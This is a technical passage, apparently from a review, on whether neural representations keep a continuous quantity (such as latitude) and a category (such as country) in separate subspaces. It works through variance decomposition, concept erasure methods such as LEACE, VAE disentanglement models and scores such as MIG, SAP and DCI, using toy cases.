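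## Do the quantity and the category lie in separate subspaces?

A latitude readout can work in every country even if changing the country also shifts cities along the latitude direction, as in the shifted version of case A. So we can't tell from a shared scale whether latitude and country use separate directions. To measure how much they overlap, we first have to find which part of the representation each variable affects.

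### Splitting the variance

Suppose the inputs cross the two variables, and let x̄(t, c) be the average representation of all inputs with quantity t and category c. We can write it as

x̄(t, c) = μ + f(t) + g(c) + h(t, c).

Here μ is the overall average. The term f(t) is the average at t over all categories, minus μ, and g(c) is the average for category c, minus μ. The interaction h(t, c) is what remains of the average for each combination of t and c after subtracting the other terms. If every combination is equally common, the variances of f, g and h add up to the total variance of the combination averages, so each term accounts for a share of it.

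In case A, f(t) is (t − ½)e₁, with a variance of 1/12. The category effect g(c) is (c − ½)e₂, with a variance of 1/4, and there is no interaction. In case D, averaging over the categories mixes the two scales:

f(t) = ½(t − ½)(e₁ + e₂)

h(t, c) = ±½(t − ½)(e₁ − e₂), with a plus sign when c = 0 and a minus sign when c = 1.

The sum of f and h lies along e₁ in one category and along e₂ in the other. Both f and h have a variance of 1/24, so the shared effect of t and the interaction are equal in size.

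The balance between the shared effect and the interaction depends on how many categories there are and how similar their scales are. If K categories have scales of equal length, and the cosine between any two is ρ, the shared effect makes up (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K of the variance due to t, and the interaction makes up the rest. With ten categories and ρ = 0.3, the interaction makes up 63%. Yet by the formula in the previous section, a probe trained on those ten categories would respond to the quantity in a new category with a slope of 0.81. So a readout can transfer well even when the interaction is large. An interaction can also appear when the scales are parallel, if the quantity moves the activations further in one category than in another.

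With real data, each average contains sampling noise, and much of it ends up in h because h is a remainder. To correct for this, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the data in half and estimate every part separately in each half. They measure a part's size by the dot product of its two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product. In simulated representations with one part set to zero, the method measured that part as almost exactly zero and gave false positives in 4 to 7% of runs, close to the intended 5%.

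Both of their variables are discrete. One is the word, such as "walk", and the other is its grammatical class, noun or verb in one test and subject or object in another. The table gives the shares at the last layer of six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

| Part | Noun or verb (78 words) | Subject or object (49 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Grammatical class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
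| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

Houghton and colleagues also measured how much the parts overlap, using random subspaces with the same number of dimensions to set the chance level. Less than 1% of the word effect lay along the class direction. That was still 4 to 13 times the chance level, so with enough data an overlap can be statistically clear but too small to matter. For nouns and verbs, 11 to 24% of the interaction lay in the directions of the word and class effects, compared with at most 2 to 6% by chance.

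The interaction also carried information about the class. After removing the word effect and the shared class direction from Pythia 1.4B's representations, the researchers could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. Removing a category's average direction therefore doesn't necessarily remove all information about the category.

A small interaction in a network may not reflect one in its training data. Small nonlinear networks trained on an artificial language with no interaction between word and class still developed one in 45% of runs at the largest width, though its median share was only 0.6%. A test of separability that requires an interaction of exactly zero would therefore be too strict.

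We can apply this decomposition to a quantity by dividing it into bins, or by regressing each activation on t, c and their product. The product captures only a difference in slope between categories, so bins are safer if the scale is curved. Both approaches need inputs from most combinations of the two variables.

### Factorisation and invariance

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, introduced two measures that separate a variable kept out of the way from a variable discarded. For a quantity t, they are

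factorisation = 1 − (variance driven by t inside the other variables' subspace) / (variance driven by t)

invariance = 1 − (variance driven by t) / (total variance).

We find the other variables' subspace by first averaging the responses over t, which leaves only the differences that the other variables cause. We then take the principal components that explain 90% of the variance in these averages. We measure the variance driven by t by varying t while holding everything else fixed. If t has no effect, its invariance is 1 and its factorisation is undefined.

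The table applies both measures to the toy cases with crossed variables.

| Case | Share of f | Share of g | Share of h | Factorisation of t | Invariance to t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Shared scale plus offset | 25% | 75% | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A, shifted: (t + c/2, c, 0) | 21% | 79% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| D. A separate scale for each category | 9% | 82% | 9% | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Case D gets a higher factorisation score than the shifted case, although D has two scales and the shifted case has only one. If we measured t from its midpoint, D's score would be exactly 1. Lindsey and Issa note that their measure doesn't require parallel scales. It tests whether the quantity varies outside the directions that distinguish the categories. We need the interaction or the parallel-direction test to tell whether the categories share a scale.

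Invariance scores are also easy to misread. Case A scores 0.75 even though t can be read out perfectly, because switching category moves the points further than changing t does. A wider range of t would lower the score even if the network stayed the same, so scores are comparable only between representations of the same inputs.

Factorisation also rises with the number of dimensions in the representation. On average, a random direction among 4,096 activations has only 1.2% of its squared length inside a 50-dimensional subspace, so even unrelated variables would score about 0.99. As with the cosines in the previous section, shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline than random directions.

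Lindsey and Issa applied the measures to recordings from 128 sites in each of two macaque visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), again using 64 objects in varying poses on varying backgrounds. Factorisation of object identity from the other information exceeded the shuffled baseline in both areas. Both factorisation and invariance were higher in IT, which comes later in visual processing. IT therefore reduced the other information and kept more of what remained outside the subspace that encodes object identity.

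They then tested how much factorisation helps a decoder identify the object. They computed the average response to each object and rotated these averages so that the main directions in which objects differ lined up with the main directions in which responses to the same object vary. The rotation preserved the variation around each average and the distances between the averages, so invariance didn't change. Factorisation fell, however, and object decoding became much worse in both areas.

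In case A, this rotation would turn (t, c, 0) into (t + c, 0, 0). It would reduce a linear probe's R² for t from 1 to 0.25 without changing the variance of the quantity or the category. Because the rotation aligns the two kinds of variation as closely as possible, the experiment shows that the angle matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the brain needs as much factorisation as it has.

Lindsey and Issa tested artificial vision networks on 100 scenes, making ten versions of each scene for each of four properties: object pose, background, lighting and camera viewpoint. Trained networks factorised all four properties more than an untrained network did. Training usually made the networks more invariant to background and lighting but less invariant to pose and viewpoint, so they became more sensitive to a chair's pose while encoding it more separately from other information.

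Networks with higher factorisation also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better, across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Invariance to pose or viewpoint was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with how well networks made these predictions. Networks that classify well also predict the brain better, but factorisation was associated with better prediction even after accounting for classification accuracy. As the researchers acknowledge, this evidence is a correlation across existing networks. They did not train a network to factorise more and then test whether it became more like a brain.

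### Erasing one variable and testing the other

Another approach is to remove everything a linear probe can use to predict the category, test whether the quantity can still be predicted, and then do the reverse. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is one way to do the removal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes it as training a linear classifier for the category, projecting the representations onto the subspace the classifier doesn't use, and repeating until no linear classifier succeeds.

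*LEACE* (2023) derives a method that needs only one step. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every category has the same average representation, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the category labels. The smallest change that achieves this is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the directions that covary with the category, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two categories, this amounts to predicting the category linearly from x and subtracting the part of x that varies linearly with that prediction. The same formula erases a quantity if we use its covariance with the activations, since a linear regression can't predict the quantity better than its mean when that covariance is zero.

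The choice of method can reverse the result. In the shifted case, (t + c/2, c, 0), INLP's first classifier uses the second activation. Removing that activation leaves t + c/2, from which a new classifier can still get the category right 75% of the time, so the next round removes the first activation too, and the quantity with it. LEACE subtracts the category's whole effect, c(½, 1, 0), at once and leaves t intact. A researcher using INLP would wrongly conclude that the quantity can't be read without the category.

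*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes how removing one variable's direction affects another's. If the two directions have a cosine of ρ, an orthogonal projection that removes one leaves only 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. An oblique projection can leave the other unchanged, but it has to stretch some vectors, and any noise along them, by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This lower bound is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99.

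The following results are for LEACE with ordinary linear probes. In the last three rows, t determines c, as in the original versions of B and C.

| Representation and inputs | R² for t after erasing c | Accuracy for c after erasing t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, crossed variables | 1 | 100% |
| D, crossed variables | 1 | 100% |
| A's representation, but t determines c | 0.25 | 67% |
| B. Category only | 0 | 50% |
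| C. Quantity only | 0 | 50% |

If the quantity survives, some linear readout of it carries no linear information about the category. This rules out B, where the quantity can be read only through the category. It doesn't establish a shared scale, because D also passes the test in both directions.

A loss is harder to interpret. B and C give identical results, so losing both variables doesn't reveal which one the network encodes. The third row also shows losses, although its representation has a separate axis for each variable. When the variables are correlated in the inputs, erasing the category also removes the differences in the quantity between categories. This happened to latitude when Barenholtz removed the country from place representations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If the information to be kept reveals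 the category, no method can completely erase the category and keep all of that information.

Erasure can also miss part of its target. After LEACE removes t from case D, the difference between the first two activations still equals t in one category and −t in the other. A linear probe trained on both categories together can't use this difference, but one trained on either category alone recovers t exactly. He, Li and colleagues (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026) call this conditional leakage and study it for pairs of yes-or-no labels. They prove that if two such labels are associated, erasing one across the whole dataset either destroys all linear information about the other or leaves the erased label linearly readable among inputs with the same value of the other label. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, the leakage persisted after LEACE in all four vision models they tested.

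An alternative to LEACE erases a label using only differences between inputs that share the other label. In chest X-rays, for example, the goal was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube without losing the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube label separately within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. For cities, this means comparing countries at matched latitudes and erasing only those differences. In case A, this removes the category axis and leaves the quantity intact, even when the variables are correlated, as long as some latitudes contain several countries.

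Any erasure needs a control, because deleting a large part of a representation can damage every readout. The usual control is to erase a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, but it should also remove the same amount of variance. A hundred random directions out of 4,096 hold about 2.4% of the variance on average, while the subspace that separates countries may hold many times that. We can match the variance by drawing the random subspace from the leading principal components. If erasing the country subspace hurts the latitude readout no more than erasing the control does, the damage isn't specific to country.

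We also have to run the probes on new inputs. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the erased variable performs at chance by construction, as He and colleagues point out, so chance performance there doesn't confirm that the erasure worked. A nonlinear probe may still recover the variable even when a linear probe can't.

### Predicting the representation from the variables

Erasure and ordinary probes test what we can decode from a representation. An encoding probe instead predicts the activations from the variables. *Beyond Decodability* fits a ridge regression from a set of known features to the activations, then refits it without each feature in turn. The increase in unexplained variance (1 − R²) measures what the omitted feature contributed beyond the others. Because every contribution is a share of the same variance, we can compare a quantity with a category directly, which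 we can't do with the R² and classification accuracy of ordinary probes.

The two kinds of probe can give conflicting results. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In the other kind of probe, however, leaving out the speaker raised the unexplained variance less than leaving out the phonetic features. A variable can be easy to read but account for little of the representation if mostly nothing else varies along its direction. After fine-tuning for speaker identification, the top layers encoded almost only the speaker, although a probe could still read the speech sounds from them with some success.

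When the quantity t and the category c are correlated in the inputs, this method leaves much of the variance unassigned. For example, when t determines c, an encoding probe that uses both variables explains all the variance in A's representation. Leaving out the category leaves 19% unexplained, and leaving out the quantity leaves 6% unexplained. Either variable can explain the remaining 75%, so the method assigns it to neither.

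Even the 19% depends on how the regression treats t. It arises because a straight line can't reproduce the category's jump at 0.5. If the regression can fit any curve in t, leaving out the category doesn't worsen the fit, since t determines the category. An encoding probe with a straight-line latitude term may therefore attribute to country an effect that is really a bend in the latitude scale. Countries also give the regression more freedom, because 150 of them add 149 free weights per activation, while a straight line adds one. *Beyond Decodability* warns that contributions depend on how many dimensions and how much detail each set of features has. Using a flexible curve for the quantity makes the comparison fairer, and testing on new inputs is necessary to detect overfitting.

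An encoding probe can also find the interaction, but only if we include a term for it. In case D, a regression on t and c leaves 9% of the variance unexplained, and adding their product explains the rest. *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* uses a similar regression on distances. It models the distance between the neural responses to two moving patterns as a weighted sum of the patterns' differences in average direction, variability of direction, and category.

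### Separate directions without separate neurons

Two variables can use perpendicular directions even if every neuron responds to both. If we rotate case A by 45 degrees, the representation becomes ((t + c)/√2, (t − c)/√2, 0). Each of the first two activations now mixes the quantity and the category, but the variance shares, the factorisation score and the results of LEACE are all the same as before. Looking for "latitude neurons" and "country neurons" would therefore miss this code. (Rescaling each activation separately, as Houghton and colleagues do to stop a few extreme ones from dominating, can change the results.)

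Posani, Wang and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, examined how common specialised groups of neurons are, using recordings from more than 14,000 units in 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a complex task. They use "categorical" to describe the neurons, not the variable. A code is categorical if the neurons fall into distinct groups, each with its own pattern of responses. They found such groups across the whole cortex, roughly following the connections between regions, but within single regions the groups were rare and limited to primary sensory areas.

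Regions with less grouping had higher-dimensional codes. In all regions, linear decoders could separate nearly as many of the two-way splits of the experimental conditions as possible. A decoder could therefore read many variables despite the lack of specialised neurons. This separability doesn't show that the variables were factorised, since randomly placed conditions are just as easy to separate.

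### Why word statistics could keep the two apart

Language models might develop separate subspaces because of how words occur in text. Karkada and colleagues extend their theory of word vectors to words that have both a continuous property and several yes-or-no attributes. The continuous property is the time of year. "Ski" belongs to winter and "beach" to summer, and each can also be singular or plural. Let tᵢ be the season of word i and let aᵢᵣ be 1 or −1 depending on whether the word has attribute r. The theory assumes that the two kinds of property affect co-occurrence independently:

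P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · [1 + C(tᵢ − tⱼ)] · Πᵣ(1 + sᵣaᵢᵣaⱼᵣ).

P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other, C depends only on how far apart their seasons are, and sᵣ is the strength of attribute r. Word vectors are useful here because the dot product of two of them approximates the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

K(tᵢ − tⱼ) + Σᵣ bᵣaᵢᵣaⱼᵣ + constant,

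where K and bᵣ come from C and sᵣ. A sum of dot products is what we get by joining vectors end to end, so each word's vector has one block for its season and a separate axis for each attribute. The season block forms a circle, because the year wraps around. Karkada and colleagues prove that the two blocks are perpendicular and that no component of the vectors mixes them. This is case A with a circle in place of the line. "Beach" and "beaches" would sit at the same angle on the circle and differ only along the axis for plurals.

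The seasonal part depends on many words. When Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months appear together in Wikipedia, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words vary with the season. However, they measured seasons, years and places one at a time, and derived the combination with attributes rather than measuring it.

The derivation depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose we modify the theory so that seasons affect co-occurrence more strongly between words with the same value of a single attribute, replacing K(tᵢ − tⱼ) with K(tᵢ − tⱼ)(1 + εaᵢaⱼ). The vectors then contain an interaction with ε times the variance of the shared seasonal effect. At ε = 1, the interaction is as large as the shared effect, and the seasonal parts of words with different attribute values have a dot product of zero. These parts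 therefore lie on two perpendicular circles, as in case D.

Houghton and colleagues' results suggest that real networks lie between these extremes, at least for words and grammatical classes. The interaction between word and class was almost absent at the embedding layer, but that isn't evidence for the theory, because "walk" enters the network as the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. The theory also assumes that every season occurs with every combination of attributes, so it doesn't directly cover cities, whose positions determine their countries.

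## What do disentanglement models and scores add?

The methods so far examine networks trained for some other purpose. Another approach is to build a network whose latent code has one part for a continuous variable and another for a discrete one, train it without labels, and check what each part encodes. Researchers call a code disentangled when each unit varies with only one property of the data. This is stricter than separability because the two variables must use different units as well as different directions.

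Most of these models are variational autoencoders (VAEs). An encoder network turns an image into a probability distribution over latent codes, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each unit. A decoder network then tries to reconstruct the image from a code z drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(image | z)] − β·KL(q(z | image) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution, q, and a fixed prior, p, usually a standard Gaussian. Averaged over the images, this divergence is an upper limit on the information that the code carries about the image, so penalising it limits that information. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE has a larger β, which tends to make different units encode different properties.

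### A slot for each kind of variable

All the units of a β-VAE are continuous. Dupont (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations*, placed a discrete slot d, which takes one of K values, next to the continuous slots z. The resulting model, JointVAE, maximises

E[log p(image | z, d)] − γ|KL(q(z | image) ‖ p(z)) − C_z| − γ|KL(q(d | image) ‖ p(d)) − C_d|.

C_z and C_d are target amounts of information for the two kinds of slot, and γ sets how strictly training enforces them. Dupont raised both targets gradually. (Gradients can't pass through a hard choice between K values, so during training the discrete slot holds K positive numbers that sum to 1, usually with most of the weight on one of them.)

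The separate targets were necessary. With a single β for both kinds of slot, the trained model ignored the discrete one. With a different β for each, the discrete slot either stayed unused or took on continuous properties. When both kinds shared one capacity target, the continuous slots used all the capacity. Serdega (2019), in *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes*, also found that the ordinary objective left a ten-way slot unused on handwritten digits. Adding a reward for information shared between the slot and the image fixed this.

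A discrete slot with ten categories can carry at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A continuous slot has no upper limit, and it carries 2.3 nats when its noise is a tenth as wide as its prior. So the shared objective doesn't require a discrete slot, even for a property with ten values.

JointVAE's discrete slot identified the digit in 88.7% of test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. That result probably came from a good training run, because when Jeong and Song (2019) trained the same kind of model ten times for *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, accuracy averaged 69% and peaked at 82%.

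### Later models

Jeong and Song's own model, CascadeVAE, has no encoder for the discrete slot. For each image, it combines the current continuous code with every category in turn, runs each combination through the decoder, and picks the category that makes the image most likely, with a penalty for using any category too often. It then holds these choices fixed while it updates the encoder and decoder, and repeats the two steps. Training starts with a heavy information penalty on every continuous slot and lifts it from one slot at a time, so that each new slot tends to encode something the earlier ones don't.

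JointVAE and CascadeVAE both treat the continuous properties as independent of the category. This is often false, since a moustache varies in size on some faces and is absent from others. Choi, Hwang and Kang (2020), in *Discond-VAE*, therefore divided the continuous slots into public ones, which describe variation common to all classes, and private ones, whose distribution depends on the class:

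p(z, w, d) = p(z)·p(d)·p(w | d).

Here z is public and w is private. The test images showed squares that moved only sideways and ellipses that moved only up and down, while both shapes varied in size and angle. A private slot can record horizontal position for squares and vertical position for ellipses. This resembles toy case D, because the meaning of a continuous slot can depend on the category.

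Biologists have a similar problem with brain cells, which differ by type and vary continuously within each type. Marghi, Gala and Sümbül (2020), in *Mixture Representation Learning with Coupled Autoencoders*, trained two or more autoencoders together. Each receives a differently altered copy of the same cell's data and has its own continuous code, but training penalises the autoencoders for choosing different categories. An alteration that preserves the cell's type should change only the continuous code, so the penalty encourages the discrete code to hold the type. They used the activity of 5,000 genes in 22,365 neurons, and 115 cell types from an earlier study.

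The table shows how often the discrete slot identified the category, averaged over repeated runs. The ranges for Discond-VAE cover its different versions.

| Model | Handwritten digits | Shapes in dSprites | Neuron types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 10% | 33% | 6% |
| JointVAE | 69% | 45% | 13% |
| CascadeVAE | 81% | 79% | 3% |
| Discond-VAE | 69–76% | 35–46% | – |
| Coupled autoencoders | 85% | 96% | 39% |

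The dSprites images show squares, ellipses and hearts in every combination of size, angle and position. CascadeVAE scored 79% on them, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points and a best score of 99.7%. It did worse on neurons than always guessing the most common type would have. Its penalty assumes that categories are about equally common, but the neuron types ranged from 16 cells to 1,404, which may explain the poor result. The 39% for the coupled autoencoders measures agreement with one published classification, and biologists still debate how far neurons form discrete types.

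More recent papers apply these models to other kinds of data. *Disentanglement of Sources in a Multi-Stream Variational Autoencoder* (2025) uses discrete slots to record which sources are present in a mixture and continuous slots for each source's properties. Rudravaram, Ramadass and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes via hybrid latent space modeling*, applied JointVAE to maps of brain connections from 7,416 people. The scans came from 25 combinations of scanner and protocol, which they called sites, and they wanted the discrete slot to separate the scans by site.

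They first showed that Dupont's capacity targets are fragile. With C_z at 50, the discrete slot separated the sites reasonably well, but at 500 and 2,000 it merged many of them. To fix this, they multiply the encoder's mean and log-variance for the continuous slots by a number λ, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 of 35,000 training steps. When λ is 0, every continuous slot has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the input, so the decoder can learn about the input only from the discrete slot. The adjusted Rand index between the discrete slot and the true sites reached 0.53, higher than they got by clustering an ordinary VAE's code with k-means. They report the improvement as significant, but they ran a t-test on 1,000 resamples of one dataset, and drawing more resamples would make almost any difference significant.

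### What the discrete slot holds

A slot labelled "discrete" can hold a continuous quantity cut into ranges instead of the category. If a model has only a two-valued slot, it reconstructs the inputs best by splitting them as k-means would with two clusters. If the quantity changes the inputs much more than the category does, that split cuts the quantity's range in half.

Dupont notes that the shapes in dSprites differ very little in pixel space, which may be why JointVAE identifies them so badly. Moving a shape changes far more pixels than changing a square into an ellipse. The number of values in the discrete slot also matters. With photographs of faces, a slot with more than 100 values began to encode the angle of the face. On handwritten digits, fewer than ten values made the model merge similar digits such as 4 and 9, while more than ten made it separate writing styles, such as a 2 with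 a curl from a 2 without one.

The continuous slots can also carry the category. When Marghi and colleagues changed JointVAE's continuous code and held the discrete slot fixed, 5 of the 10 genes that mark particular cell types also changed. In their coupled model, these marker genes stayed the same. Rudravaram and colleagues plotted only the continuous slots of their model and found that the points separated by site and followed scanner settings. This is evidence of a meaningful code, as they say, but it also means that both parts of the code contained site information.

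Mutual information gives a direct way to check for this. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b),

where the entropy H(a) is the uncertainty about a. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) compares two blocks of a latent code in this way. With the discrete slot as one block and all the continuous slots as the other, its formula becomes

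[I(c; d) − I(c; z)] / H(c).

The result is 1 if only the discrete slot identifies the category, −1 if only the continuous slots do, and 0 if both do equally well or neither does. Because 0 has two possible meanings, the two terms should be reported separately.

### Three scores

Most scores compare single slots instead of blocks. The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks whether one slot knows much more about a variable v than any other slot does:

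MIG(v) = [I(z₍₁₎; v) − I(z₍₂₎; v)] / H(v).

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the slots with the most and second-most information about v. The overall score is the average over the variables.

Separated attribute predictability (SAP), from Kumar and colleagues in 2017, has the same form but uses predictions. S(i, v) is how well slot i alone predicts v, measured by R² for a quantity and by classification accuracy for a category, and

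SAP(v) = S₍₁₎(v) − S₍₂₎(v),

the difference between the best and second-best slots.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018). It starts with a probe for each variable that can use all the slots. Let Rᵢⱼ be how much the probe for variable j relies on slot i, and let Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ be the share of slot i's importance that belongs to variable j. With J variables, the disentanglement of slot i is

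Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_J Pᵢⱼ,

which is 1 if the slot matters for only one variable and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each slot by its share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula across slots for each variable, and informativeness is how well the probes predict.

All three can handle a quantity and a category together, but none puts them on the same scale. In SAP, a useless slot has an R² of 0 for a quantity but an accuracy of 50% for a two-way category. The largest possible gap is therefore 1 for the quantity and 0.5 for the category, so a perfect code such as case A scores only 0.75. DCI uses regression for the quantity and classification for the category, and the importances from the two may not be comparable unless we scale them to the same total.

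MIG and completeness also depend on whether we count a discrete slot as one slot or several. Software usually stores a ten-way slot as ten units, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. If the digits are equally common, each unit carries the same information about the digit, so counting the units as ten slots gives even a perfect code a MIG of 0 for the digit. Completeness for the digit is then 1 − ln 10/ln 20, or 0.23, if the model also has ten continuous slots. If we count the ten units as one slot, both scores are 1.

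Choi and colleagues point out that most disentanglement scores assume continuous slots, so they scored only the continuous slots and properties. This can change results more than the choice of model does. One popular score holds a property fixed across a batch of images, finds the slot that varies least, and measures how well that slot predicts which property was fixed. With shape and the discrete slot included, Dupont reported 69% for JointVAE on dSprites, and Jeong and Song reported 73 to 75%. Choi and colleagues left both out and reported 92 to 99%. The training runs also differed, but a code can do well on this version of the score even if its discrete slot fails to identify the shape.

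### How the number of bins changes the score

MIG divides by the entropy of the variable, which is ln K for K equally common categories. A continuous quantity has no comparable entropy, because its differential entropy depends on the units. If latitudes are spread evenly over 100 degrees, their differential entropy is ln 100 in degrees but 0 in units of 100 degrees, and MIG would then divide by zero. Researchers therefore usually cut the quantity into bins and treat it as a category.

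The number of bins can decide which of two codes looks better. Let t be uniform between 0 and 1. One code has t in its first slot and, in its second slot, a copy that records only whether t exceeds 0.5, as in case E. The other has a single active slot that records only which quarter of the range t falls in. With B equal bins, where B is a power of 2, the entropy is log₂B bits. In the first code, the exact slot carries all of that and the thresholded copy carries 1 bit, so

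MIG = (log₂B − 1) / log₂B.

With at least four bins, the slot in the second code carries 2 bits regardless of the number of bins, B. Its MIG is 2/log₂B.

| Bins | Exact quantity plus a thresholded copy | Quantity rounded to quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The code that has discarded almost all detail about the quantity gets a perfect score with four bins but scores lower than the other code with 16. Neither code changed, so a MIG for a continuous variable means little without the number of bins, and it is worth checking whether a comparison holds for several bin counts.

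### Estimating mutual information for mixed variables

Some estimators avoid bins by using distances between neighbouring points. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, gives one for a category and a continuous slot. For each of N points, we find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same category, then count the points m of any category within that distance. If N_c is the number of points in the point's own category, the estimate is

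I ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − mean of ψ(N_c) − mean of ψ(m),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the categories occupy separate parts of the slot, the k neighbours are the only points within that distance, so m = k. For two equally common categories, the estimate is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the slot is unrelated to the category, half of the nearby points belong to the other category, so m is about 2k and the estimate is close to 0.

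Ross's method fails if a slot is partly continuous and partly discrete. For example, the first activation in case D equals t when c = 0 and exactly 0 when c = 1. The points with c = 1 are all at distance 0 from one another, so m is N/2 for each. With 1,000 points and k = 3, the correct value is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives about −2, which is impossible. Sparse autoencoder features have the same form, since they are zero on most inputs. Common software avoids the problem by adding a little noise to break the ties.

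Gao, Kannan, Oh and Viswanath (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, count the ties instead. For each point, they find the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in both variables together, then count the points within that distance in each variable separately, n_a and n_b. The estimate is

I ≈ mean of [ψ(k′) + ln N − ln(n_a + 1) − ln(n_b + 1)],

where k′ is normally k, but is the number of tied points if the distance is 0. For the c = 1 points in case D, k′, n_a and n_b are all about N/2, so each contributes the correct ln 2.

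Even a good estimator doesn't make the two kinds of variable comparable. Information about a category can't exceed its entropy, while a slot that holds a quantity exactly has infinite information about it. In that case, a neighbour-based estimate depends mostly on the sample size and grows by about 2.3 nats with each tenfold increase. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) cites a proof of a similar limit for estimators that compute a guaranteed lower bound, which can't grow faster than log n for n samples. For noisy Gaussian variables the information is −½ ln(1 − R²), so a slot that predicts a quantity with an R² of 0.99 has 2.3 nats, the same as one that identifies ten digits perfectly.

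Comparisons between models are safer than absolute values. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* used a neighbour-based estimator and a neural one, which gave different values but consistent rankings. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating latent codes, uses neighbour-based estimators with k = 3, one for regression and another for classification.

### Rotated codes and correlated variables

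The toy cases show how badly the scores can mislead even when we know every quantity exactly. The table uses 16 bins for MIG and linear probes for DCI, with importances scaled to sum to 1 for each variable. For SAP, we treat a slot that never changes as no better than guessing.

| Representation | Inputs | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Shared scale plus offset | Crossed | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
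| A, rotated by 45 degrees | Crossed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D. A separate scale for each category | Crossed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A's representation | t determines c | 0.38 | 0.13 | 1 |
| B. Category only | t determines c | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| C. Quantity only | t determines c | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the rotated version of case A, each of the first two slots predicts t with an R² of 0.25 and identifies the category perfectly, so neither slot is better than the other and every score drops to 0. Rotation doesn't change the factorisation measured on subspaces, so a low score can mean only that the code doesn't line up with its units. This alignment matters to someone who wants a separate control for each property, but a layer can encode latitude and country separably without it.

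DCI gives D the same perfect score as A. The probe for t uses the first two slots and the probe for c uses the third, so each slot is used to predict only one variable, even though the quantity has a different scale in each category. Scoring each class separately and averaging, as Choi and colleagues do, also fails to detect the difference in scale, because one slot holds t perfectly within each class.

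The last three rows are worse. On inputs where t determines c, MIG and SAP both score a code that holds only the category higher than one with a separate slot for each variable. MIG also gives a perfect score to the code that holds only the quantity. Both scores reward concentrating the information about a variable in one slot, and neither penalises a slot for encoding two variables. DCI does penalise this, but its result can depend on the probe. With A's representation on these inputs, a decision tree could identify the category equally well from either slot, and DCI would be 0 if the tree used the first.

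In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested scores on codes they built by hand, so that training could not cause the errors. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each variable with one slot and averages the correlations. When every slot mixed all the variables, this score approached 1 as the variables became more correlated, although the code stayed equally mixed. DCI had the opposite error and fell close to 0, which made these codes hard to tell from useless ones.

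The mean correlation coefficient can also mislead when a code has too few slots or too many. It was 1 for a code that kept only one of ten variables, because it scores only the matched pairs. It was 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many slots as samples, because some slot will correlate with each variable by chance. Joshi and colleagues recommend using many more samples than slots and reporting the score of a random code. A few hundred inputs are far too few for a layer with 4,096 activations. The R² of a linear probe on new data was the most reliable of the measures they studied, though it can't distinguish a rotated code from an aligned one.

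They also considered variables that are determined by other variables. If two variables together determine a third, a code can leave out the third without losing information, but none of the scores accounted for this. For example, a code that held only exact coordinates could be scored as if it had lost the country. Their tests did not include discrete variables such as country.

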